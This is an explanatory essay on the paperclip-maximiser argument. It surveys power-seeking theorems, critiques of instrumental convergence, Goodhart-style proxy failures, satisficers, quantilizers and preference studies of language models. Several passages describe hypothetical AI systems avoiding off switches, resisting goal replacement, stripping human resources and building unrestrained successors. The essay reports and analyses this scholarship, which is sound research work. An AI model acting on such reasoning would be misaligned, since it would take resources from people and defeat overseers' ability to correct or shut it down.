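Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe to test whether an agent that cares about a region would treat it well. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 1, a 0 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X in that cell. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s in the universe, with each region's 1s multiplied by that region's weight.

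If the agent gives humanity's region a weight of zero, it burns nearly all of that region. Suppose the other regions start with at least as many 0s as ours has cells. Then every optimal plan burns all our cells, or all but one. If two of our cells were left and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the cells and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0s remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned cells in regions it cares about to power some of its changes, and it would have done better to burn ours.

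A weight above zero doesn't make a region safe. Suppose a 1 in our region is worth 2 points and a 1 in another region is worth 5. The agent will burn our 1 to turn a 0 there into a 1, for a net gain of 3 points, even though it values what it burned. If a third region has a spare 0, the agent will burn that instead and our 1 survives, so what happens to us can depend on what other resources are available.

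If the agent gives our region a high weight instead, it turns many of our 0s into 1s and burns the others. If the people who live there wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent, whatever its values are, doesn't leave our region alone. This is slightly too strong, even in the toy universe, because a region with the highest weight that contained only 1s from the start would already be exactly as the agent wanted it, and so would survive untouched.

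This is a reason to be careful about *w*, which in the paperclip case was the value of leaving the region as it was. An agent might instead value the number of people in the region, and rebuild it to hold as many as possible. The people would be spared, in a sense, but they would lose the life they had there.

### What the model assumes

The model treats the regions as independent, so what the agent does in one can affect another only through the resources it gains or uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this isn't entirely realistic, since physics has no such boundaries. The simplification matters if a region is reserved for other values, because an agent could leave the Earth's surface alone and still kill everyone on it by collecting all the sunlight before it reached them.

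The agent also knows everything relevant and always finds the best plan, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model may be a poor guide to which plans a limited system would find. They argue that a sufficiently powerful system which only roughly maximises its score would still very probably strip the same regions if it could work out how. That seems reasonable for a superintelligence, but it leaves open when a weaker system would start to do this.

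In the model, the only downside of acting is the resources it uses, since the agent doesn't mind effort or interfering with others. If people resist, their resistance matters only because overcoming it takes more resources. In the small case, if that took another 4 units, stripping the region would use 6 units and yield 5, so even an indifferent agent would leave it alone. The model also places the agent outside its universe, not made of the same stuff as everything else, and can include other powerful agents only if their reactions can be predicted.

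Finally, the agent must have a use for what it takes. An agent that wanted exactly ten paperclips, and was certain it had them, would gain nothing by taking the region's resources.

### From regions to options

Later researchers tried to prove a more general result that did not depend on dividing the universe into regions. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the paths leading on from one state include a copy of all the paths from another, with the states relabelled, the first state gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and the best plan also tends to lead there.

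Their result is easiest to see with an off switch. Imagine a robot that can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three exits, each leading to a place where it can stay for ever. It is patient enough that only its final situation matters. Suppose we assign four different rewards at random to the four possible final situations. Three times in four, the highest reward will be beyond the room, and the robot will prefer to stay on. So even without knowing what the robot wants, we can tell that it will probably avoid the off switch, because being off is only one of the four situations.

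Turner and his colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the best plans would also tend to involve accumulating resources, to the detriment of any other agents. This is the part of their work that matters most for the paperclip story.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems give little support to the view that AI will probably disempower humanity. Even if power would help most agents achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, still less that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law, which means that in the small case his *w* is larger than the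 profit.

Thorstad objects to the region model partly because its results are obvious. We already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity wouldn't treat it well, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The third theorem is more interesting, since it covers agents that do care, but it shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another. Most decision-makers do that, and often should. To show that AI is dangerous, someone would have to show that these trade-offs are likely to be catastrophic.

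Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model isn't surprising and is meant only to make an intuition precise. This unsurprising result is enough for the paperclip story, because the paperclip maximiser by definition has no concern for humanity. Thorstad's objection applies to anyone who uses the theorem to show that AI systems in general would behave this way.

Thorstad also asks who chose the weights, which set how much each region of the Bit Universe counts. He expects that human designers would give humanity's region a high weight, and the same reasoning would then predict that the agent moves resources *into* our region. This follows from the theorem, but it assumes that designers can give an agent the weights they intend. In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, designers fail to do this, and the region model does not settle whether real designers would fail too. A high weight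 would also bring back the problem of the people who wanted a particular pattern.

Thorstad suggests several ways of making an agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another, such as aversion to risk, or a limit on how much utility it can get. Another is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge a plan not to be catastrophic, and multiply the plan's utility by that probability or by its square. In the small case, if stripping the region has a 10 per cent chance of being judged not catastrophic, its 13 paperclips count as 1.3, and the agent prefers the 10 it can make without stripping anything. But if stripping would give it 10,000 paperclips, they count as 1,000, or as 100 if the probability is squared, and the agent strips the region. The penalty fails when the gains are large enough, and a paperclip maximiser can always imagine larger ones. Thorstad's alternative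 is to ignore every plan whose probability falls below a fixed level. This avoids the problem, but it depends on the agent making honest estimates and on people understanding what they are judging.

Thorstad challenges Turner and his colleagues by imagining that the off switch is replaced with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more paths than the rest of the world, and the theorem implies that most agents would rather go there. A sophisticated agent might see that all these states are much the same and not count them separately. But then we can't predict what it will do by counting states, which was how we concluded that it would avoid being switched off. If the agent really would go to Dreamland, then providing one is an easy way to keep it harmless.

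He makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts at random, helping her would usually not be the best one, but this gives us no reason to expect a half-decent person to attack her. We can predict what an agent will do by counting possible goals only if its goals are something like a random draw. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends his criticism to a leading informal defence of instrumental convergence. He argues that neither this defence nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that AI is an existential threat.

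### Agents with random desires

Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires were drawn at random, the case for instrumental convergence would be weaker than Bostrom thought. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia. The draw favours no possible world in advance, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that, for any two acts, she is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second. So if all we know about Sia is that she has desires, she is as likely to prefer stripping the Earth as leaving it alone.

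With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds that she somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one particular world could be very good or very bad by her standards. An act that could produce any of a hundred worlds averages out the good and the bad, so it is rarely the best option. In one of his examples, her probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This preference is mild and has no obvious connection with resources. It might even count against developing a new technology, since that often makes the future harder to predict.

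Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four other prizes on later days. If we know nothing about her tastes, there is a one in five chance that today's prize is her favourite, so she will probably wait. But Gallow doubts that this tendency would lead her to get rid of us. Other people keep presenting an agent with new decisions, so she might have fewer choices in a universe without humans. And one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

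Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what is worth having from what is worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. The region model partly accounts for this difference, because its agent takes resources only if they exceed the resources it uses to get them. But an agent may also mind losing other things, such as time. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources just makes that person wait longer.

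However, his random draw is an odd model of a goal, because it allows Sia to love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a single paperclip more. Real goals, including stupid ones, usually have more pattern, and agents that value similar worlds similarly may have more use for general-purpose resources. We already know the whole pattern of a paperclip maximiser's goal, so we don't need to model it as a random draw. Gallow's result does undermine the idea that logic alone makes resources worth taking for nearly every goal. Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion by examining what it means to promote a goal.

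### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney, a more sympathetic critic, thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence and tries to say exactly what it is. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice lets the agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If it widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, almost any agent is certain to prefer it.

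Most real choices, though, make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, so it is often impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first path, because it guarantees a perfect outcome, while the second gives only a five-in-six chance of one. If the agent instead finds one outcome perfect and three worthless, it prefers the second path, which gives it a probability of a half instead of a third. Neither path gives more power to agents in general, and we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goal.

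A paperclip maximiser is about as hard to satisfy as an agent can be. An Earth made entirely of paperclips is worth almost nothing to it compared with a galaxy of them. So it will want whatever kind of power gives it a chance at the very best outcomes, even if a less ambitious plan would be safer.

The uncertainty about which path is more powerful matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most maximisers, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to try. Suppose an agent would get everything it wants if it seized control, and nothing if it tried and failed. If it can get 90 per cent of what it wants without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. A paperclip maximiser that manages a factory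 is getting practically none of what it wants, so even a small chance of success could justify trying, unless waiting would improve its chances. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for absolute power and trying for it is dangerous, we may be able to predict rather little from instrumental convergence.

One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who all want the same toppings and are so meek that they would accept whatever anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But one agent's power can come at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. People and a paperclip maximiser both need the same atoms, and the maximiser has no reason to give way.

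### What survives the criticism

Bostrom's step from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued by many agents" is the weakest part of the argument. The theorems don't show that a typical AI would seize resources, let alone on a scale that would end human control. Either claim needs evidence about real systems' goals and the situations they will face.

The claim about the paperclip maximiser itself holds up much better. If an agent gives no weight to a region, has a use for more material, and would get more from the region than it uses up in taking it, then leaving the region alone is a mistake by the agent's own standard. None of the critics denies this, and Thorstad calls the corresponding claim about indifferent agents plausible. The claim about the maximiser doesn't depend on most goals being like the maximiser's, or on the agent wanting power for its own sake.

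An agent would spare a region if it cared about the region itself, and that concern could be small in absolute terms as long as it outweighed the value of the paperclips the agent could make there. An agent that valued leaving the Earth alone slightly more than the paperclips it could make from it would leave it alone, but it would still strip every other region for which it had no such concern.

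## Does pursuing one measure squeeze out everything else, and would a modest goal help?

Hardly anybody would deliberately build a machine whose goal left out forests and people. But designers can only write down what they think of and know how to measure, so a real machine's goal would probably include some of what people care about and omit the rest. We might hope that a goal containing half of what matters would get us about half the benefit.

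A proxy is a measure that designers give an agent to optimise in place of everything they care about. Proxies tend to fail when somebody optimises them hard. People call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a government judges schools by exam results, for example, a school can raise its results by dropping music and drilling its pupils on old papers, and eventually parents can learn much less from the results about the school's quality.

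*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when pursuing an incomplete proxy does more harm than good. The model covers one of several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the same one at work in the music lessons. The proxy omits something that competes with it for the same resources.

### Limited room

The model world has L attributes, and people value all of them, so more of any one makes the world better if the others stay the same. But each attribute uses some of a limited resource, which could stand for time, money or matter. Each also has a minimum value.

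The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. Increasing any of those J attributes always raises the proxy. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot works.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute ended up above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped there.

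A paperclip maximiser strips a region it is indifferent to by the same kind of exchange. But in this model, the designers may have remembered to include ninety-nine of the hundred things they care about, and the hundredth still falls to its lowest possible level.

The theorem depends on the omitted thing using up room without helping the proxy. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, objects that many things exist in large quantities though nobody is trying to maximise them, such as the carbon dioxide the modern world produces. That is true of by-products and useful tools, and a paperclip maximiser would keep power stations for as long as it needed electricity. But as someone replies in the same discussion, industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. To survive, music and friendship would have to be useful for making paperclips, and it is hard to see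 how they would be.

### Better at first, then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving some attributes to their minimum need not be bad overall, because people might gain more from the others than they lose. They illustrate what can happen using a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The site's value is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

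The numbers below are made up to fit those formulas, and no attribute can fall below zero. The site starts with little revenue and a happy community.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of room, because its square goes from 1 to 4, and the robot can free that room by lowering C from 7 to about 6.8. People gain 1 and lose about 0.2. The exchange gets worse as A and B grow, and beyond (5, 5, 5, 5) people lose more than they gain. On the last stretch, the robot lowers C and D by 1 each to raise A and B by 0.07 each. It doesn't stop earlier because the proxy is still going up.

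Anyone who tested this robot for a while and saw the value rise from 16 to 20 would think it was doing its job.

Still, the final value of 14.1 is only about 2 below where the site began, which is hardly a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives two conditions for ruin, meaning that the robot eventually pushes the value below any chosen level. First, any change to the world must become either impossible or bad if it goes far enough. (Mathematically, for every value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

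The first condition fails if people can always swap one good for another at a fair rate. If giving up a unit of C always yielded a unit of A, and people valued the two equally, they would lose nothing by having only A. The condition holds if each further unit of a good is less valuable or takes up more room than the last, as is true of most things.

The floor makes an enormous difference. Take a world with two goods, speed and comfort, whose value is the sum of their levels. There are 12 units of room. A level *s* above zero uses *s* + *s*² units, and each unit below zero frees one more unit. The best arrangement is 2 of each, for a total of 4. Now let a robot maximise speed alone:

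- If comfort cannot fall below 0, speed reaches 3 and the total is 3.
- If comfort can fall to −18, speed reaches 5 and the total is −13.
- If comfort can fall to −98, speed reaches 10 and the total is −88.

A level below zero would mean something like pain. Death probably belongs near zero, with prolonged suffering far below it. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to make people suffer unless that helped it make paperclips, so it would leave most of what we care about at zero rather than at minus 98. The theorem therefore predicts an empty universe more readily than one full of suffering.

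### How much is lost if one thing is missing?

The website's value fell so little because people could make up for the loss of one attribute with more of another. If they need all four attributes, so that the site is only as good as the worst of them, its value rises from 1 to 5 along the same path and then falls to zero.

Yudkowsky thinks that human values are more like this. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom. It might spend the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but can't enjoy them because it isn't conscious, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that any one of several such omissions would ruin the future, but not that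 every omission would.

Yudkowsky would be happy with a future very different from the present, such as a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures we couldn't understand. But he argues that even this future is something humans want, and that it won't come about unless someone with the relevant values works for it.

Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not get bored, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. He says a maximiser needs to explore only until further searching isn't worth it, and can then repeat the best thing it has found for ever. That seems right, and it fits the paperclip maximiser very well. But he mostly illustrates the essay's claim and leaves the full defence to his other writing. The examples show that leaving out some values would be terrible if an agent optimised hard enough, but they don't show how many of our values are like that.

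*On the fragility of values* distinguishes leaving something out of a goal from adding something to it. It supposes that a good utility function U is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, the machine has no reason to provide any, and U falls to zero. If they include every component but also add an unwanted term W, which is always between 0 and 1, hardly anything is lost. Suppose the best possible world scores 500 on U. The machine's total, U + W, must be at least 500, because it could have chosen that world. W supplies at most 1 of that total, so U is at least 499.

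By the same arithmetic, adding a little kindness to a paperclip maximiser would help very little. If each paperclip adds 1 to the agent's total and kindness can add at most 1, the agent will give up at most one paperclip to be kind.

### Correcting the proxy

The trouble may come from trying to write down the whole goal at once. Another commenter on *On the fragility of values* compares this to memorising a twelve-digit phone number before writing any of it down. People make far fewer mistakes if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections.

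Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. In their revised model, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. These checks aren't enough if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacts. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot reduces omitted attributes only to improve the ones in the proxy.

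People should then choose as the proxy the attributes that add the most value per unit of room. At the start of the website example, these are A and B. The robot improves them until all four attributes reach 5, and the designers should then switch it off, because no feasible state is worth more than 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of improvement holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react and doesn't interfere with their corrections. A website may meet these conditions, but a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would not, because it would resist having its goal replaced, which would mean fewer paperclips.

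Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this rule can prevent any gain at all. If C and D must stay at 7 in the website example, the squares of A and B can add up to no more than 2, so the robot can't improve on A = B = 1 and the community's well-being stays the same. The designers would also have to protect a large number of things they hadn't thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is a hard problem.

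In theory, combining the two methods works best. People repeatedly let the robot trade off only the attributes that give the most and the least extra value per unit of room, while holding everything else fixed. The world then converges on the best feasible state, provided the assumptions behind both methods hold.

### When a small value gets something

An agent might also have a goal that includes what we care about but gives it very little weight. Suppose it has T units of resources and spends *r* on paperclips and *h* on some other value, such as human welfare, which it multiplies by a small number *w*. How much the other value receives depends on *w*, but even more on how quickly the benefit to the agent of an extra unit of each declines.

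Say the agent maximises

*r* + *w* × *h*

Moving a unit from *h* to *r* loses *w* and gains 1. If *w* is less than 1, this is an improvement no matter how many units the agent has already moved, so it keeps going until *h* is zero. The other value therefore gets nothing, whether *w* is a billionth or 0.99.

Now say the agent maximises

log *r* + *w* × log *h*

Logarithms have diminishing returns, so going from one unit to two adds as much as going from a million to two million. A very small extra amount of resources is worth 1/*r* per unit if the agent uses it for paperclips and *w*/*h* per unit if it uses it for the other value. At the best division these are equal, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving some resources across. So *h* = *w* × *r*, and since *r* and *h* add up to T, the other value gets the share *w*/(1 + *w*). If *w* is a billionth, that share is almost exactly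 a billionth of the resources.

The two halves of the goal can have different shapes. The next table shows what happens when the agent has a trillion units and *w* is a billionth.

| What the agent maximises | Units that go to the other value |
|---|---|
| *r* + *w* × *h* | 0 |
| *r* + *w* × log *h* | one billionth |
| √*r* + *w* × √*h* | one millionth |
| log *r* + *w* × log *h* | 1,000 |
| log *r* + *w* × *h* | 999 billion |

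The agent in the bottom row cares a billion times more about its first paperclip than about a unit of the other value. But each further paperclip matters less to it, and once it has used a billion units on them, another unit is worth less than a billionth of the first. Everything after that goes to the other value, whose returns never diminish. In the second row, paperclips have constant returns and the other value has diminishing ones, so the other value gets the same billionth of a unit however large T becomes.

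So a tiny weight can lead to a tiny share of the universe, nearly all of it, or none. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee a share proportional to the weight. If value grows with the square root of resources, the share is roughly the square of the weight, so a weight of a billionth leads to a share of a billionth of a billionth.

The logarithm also guarantees that the agent leaves something for the other value, because log *h* goes to minus infinity as *h* approaches zero, which makes leaving nothing infinitely bad. Replacing log *r* and log *h* with log(1 + *r*) and log(1 + *h*) removes this guarantee, and the agent then leaves nothing for the other value until it has about a billion units in total. Whether this agent leaves anything therefore depends on its total resources, which is not true of a paperclip maximiser.

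We don't know which row would describe a real superintelligence. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with any of these kinds, so high intelligence is no reason to expect a goal that leaves room for other values.

### A million paperclips and no more

The simplest way to make the agent less greedy is to give it a limited goal. For example, it could score 1 for making a million paperclips and 0 for making fewer, with nothing extra for making more.

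Bostrom considered giving the agent a modest goal in *Superintelligence* and thought it would probably fail. After making the paperclips, the agent can't be completely sure that it has made them, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes the same problem for an agent that wants only ten paperclips. The agent always does better by becoming a little more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

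Suppose each count of the paperclips reduces the chance of an undetected mistake to a tenth of what it was. After nine counts the chance is one in a billion. A tenth count would raise the agent's expected score by only 0.9 billionths, but the agent has no other use for its resources, so it counts again. At some point it starts building better counting machines out of whatever is nearby. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

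The agent keeps counting because everything except its goal is worth zero to it, and a smaller goal doesn't change that. If each count lowered the outcome's value to the agent by just a billionth on the same scale, it would stop after the ninth. An agent with even a weak reason to leave the planet alone would soon stop checking.

A deadline also helps. If the agent must have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing it does afterwards can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep counting them. But this only works if finishing late counts for nothing. Gallow's milk-fetching agent has no such deadline, since late milk is still better than none. Once it had delivered the milk, it could turn the neighbourhood into computers to make sure the milk had really arrived.

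An agent that wants a million paperclips every year has a different reason for restraint. If it seized the Earth's resources to recount this year's batch, people might fight back and endanger next year's. After a few thousand counts, a revolt is much more likely than a mistake in the count. This protects people only while they are strong enough to threaten the agent's production.

### Good enough

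The agent would also stop counting if it accepted, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. An agent like this, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, is called a satisficer. The American economist Herbert Simon coined the term and argued that people usually decide this way because they rarely have the time or information to find the best option.

But many plans may reach the level. If the agent makes a million paperclips and counts them twice, it has a 99 per cent chance of success. If it first takes over every steelworks on Earth, the chance might be 99.9999 per cent. Both are above 95 per cent, so a satisficer may choose either.

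Yudkowsky gives a sharper version of this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. Building a maximiser is also an effective way to reach a set level of utility. He compares a satisficer to a very lazy person who can make hard-working genies, since making them might be the laziest option. A lazy AI could similarly build a successor that isn't lazy, or rewrite its own code. Armstrong made this case in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page.

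It is a bit strong to say that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximiser, because by definition it has no preference among plans that are good enough. Which one it chooses depends on how it searches. If it tries simple plans first and stops at the first success, it will make its paperclips and may never consider building a maximiser. If the task is too hard for any simple plan, such as curing cancer, it may well consider building one. A satisficer could leave nearly the whole universe to others and still meet its goal, but anyone who counts on this is relying on the order in which it considers plans.

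### Picking from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed a type of agent called a quantilizer that avoids some of this problem (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). It starts with a list of possible actions and the probability that something safe and ordinary, such as a human, would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top portion, weighted by those probabilities.

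If a human factory manager were equally likely to choose any of a thousand plans for making paperclips, and only the most productive plan stripped an inhabited region, the manager would have a one in a thousand chance of choosing that plan. A maximiser would be certain to choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the most productive tenth would have a one in a hundred chance, because it would be choosing among a hundred plans.

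If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction *q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the human. If no action has a negative cost, the expected cost is also at most 1/*q* times the human's, which means ten times for the top tenth and a hundred times for the top hundredth. This limit holds even if nobody has told the agent what the costs are. Taylor also showed that no other method does better within the same limit on costs.

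The objection about building maximisers applies less to a quantilizer that imitates humans. Humans very rarely respond to an order for paperclips by building a superintelligent maximiser, so the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

But the protection depends on the list of ordinary actions, and it weakens when the agent has to act many times. If ten decisions in a row can each make an unusual step ten times as likely, an unusual ten-step plan can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions to address this. The method also doesn't help if every plan in the top tenth is harmful, because the agent then picks one of them at random.

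Taylor's guarantee also assumes that anything missing from the agent's utility function can only make an action worse than it seems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the missing things can make an action better, but only up to some limit. Without a limit, the guarantee fails. Suppose that one of the manager's thousand plans would save a million lives and each of the others would kill a hundred people. On average the manager does a great deal of good. But if the life-saving plan makes too few paperclips to be in the top tenth, the quantilizer is certain to choose a plan that kills a hundred people.

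Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple computer games. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its stated goal was to lean forwards as far as possible, and a system trained to maximise the lean fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising system in all three games. Compared with a system that imitated human players, they did clearly better only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of recordings. They did somewhat worse in the other two, one of which, a pinball game, was the only game to meet the conditions for the guarantee. These small tests used rough approximations of the method, but they don't suggest that quantilizers are much more skilled than systems that imitate people.

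Making a quantilizer more capable can also make it more dangerous. An agent that imitates humans will leave about as much to others as humans do, and choosing from the top tenth of the actions humans might take makes it only moderately more capable. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs to choose from roughly the top millionth to find it reliably. A disaster then becomes up to a million times as likely as it would be with a human in charge.

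### Charging for effort, and impatience

Designers could instead subtract something from the agent's score for the resources it uses. A fixed charge doesn't stop a paperclip maximiser. If every paperclip takes one unit of energy and the charge is 0.1 per unit, each paperclip still adds 0.9, and the agent wants as many as before. The charge has to rise faster than the benefit. An agent that makes *n* paperclips and maximises

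*n* − *n*²/2,000,000

stops at a million, because the next one would add more to the charge than to the score.

A penalty for using energy will make an agent stop at a modest goal only if it covers everything done on the agent's behalf. If it covers only the energy the agent itself uses, the agent can build another machine to use the energy instead. If it covers every later consequence of the agent's actions, somebody has to define and measure those consequences. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2017 that an agent should be penalised for any difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been without the agent. That would protect people, forests and distant stars, even if nobody had thought to mention them. It would also discourage the agent from curing a disease, since that changes the world a great deal.

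Impatience limits the agent in another way. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that agents with short time horizons would have less reason to invest in infrastructure instead of starting work on their goal straight away. Suppose a paperclip loses 1 per cent of its value for each year the agent has to wait. A paperclip in a thousand years is then worth about one twenty-three-thousandth of a paperclip today. One that requires a journey of a hundred thousand years, roughly the time light takes to cross our galaxy, is worth too little to justify sending a probe.

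This agent would leave most of the universe alone but not us, because the Earth is the nearest source of material and a few decades are enough to use a lot of it. Its impatience would protect a large share of the universe for any other values that might arise there, but would do nothing for human survival. To protect people, the agent would have to be so impatient that it never built more factories, which would make it of little use for building anything.

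### One unlimited part is enough

Modest agents are possible, but Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would stop after building one. In his example, an AI escapes to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI. Even if the first superintelligence left us all the sunlight we needed, the next one might not.

He also suspects that modesty is an extra feature, arguing that a utility function that covers the whole world is simpler than one with additional machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training produces a messy goal with a hundred pieces, at least one of them will probably have no such limit, and the agent can always do a little better on that piece by using a little more energy. The bottom row of the table above shows this case. The agent soon has enough of everything it wants in moderation, and it spends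 the remaining resources on whatever it wants without limit, even if it cares about that a billion times less.

That argument depends heavily on the word "probably", which Yudkowsky doesn't support with evidence about how training shapes goals. A mixture of a hundred pieces might also include one that favours people. People could get something from that piece if the agent valued spending the first few units of resources on it more than spending them on the unlimited piece. They would get nothing from it if its value grew in proportion to the resources spent, but more slowly than that of the unlimited piece.

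## Do the AI systems built so far behave like single-goal maximisers?

Yudkowsky's guess that a trained mind would want at least one thing without limit is partly a claim about what training produces, so researchers can compare it with existing systems. Most of their experiments use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these models to predict text. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of output that scored well more frequent. Nobody writes a utility function into such a model, so if it has one, researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

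A paperclip maximiser would rank every outcome by the number of paperclips in it and make consistent choices based on that ranking. It would keep the same goal however long the job took, and always seek more paperclips.

### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in the preferences of 23 AI models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A contradiction would appear as a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

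They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because models don't always answer the same question in the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the parrot averages 2, the kayak averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. Functions like this predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

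So more capable models look somewhat more like utility maximisers. But an agent with a utility function can have several goals. Someone who wants friends, music and a garden, and trades them off consistently, has a utility function too. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of a good, such as numbers of lives in various countries, a logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well. The paperclip maximiser's utility instead rises in a straight line with the number of paperclips. An agent with logarithmic curves for several goods would still want more of each, but it would spread its resources among them.

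In a result that looks less comforting, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. Bostrom would expect this of an agent that uses its current goal to judge whether that goal should change. They add that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

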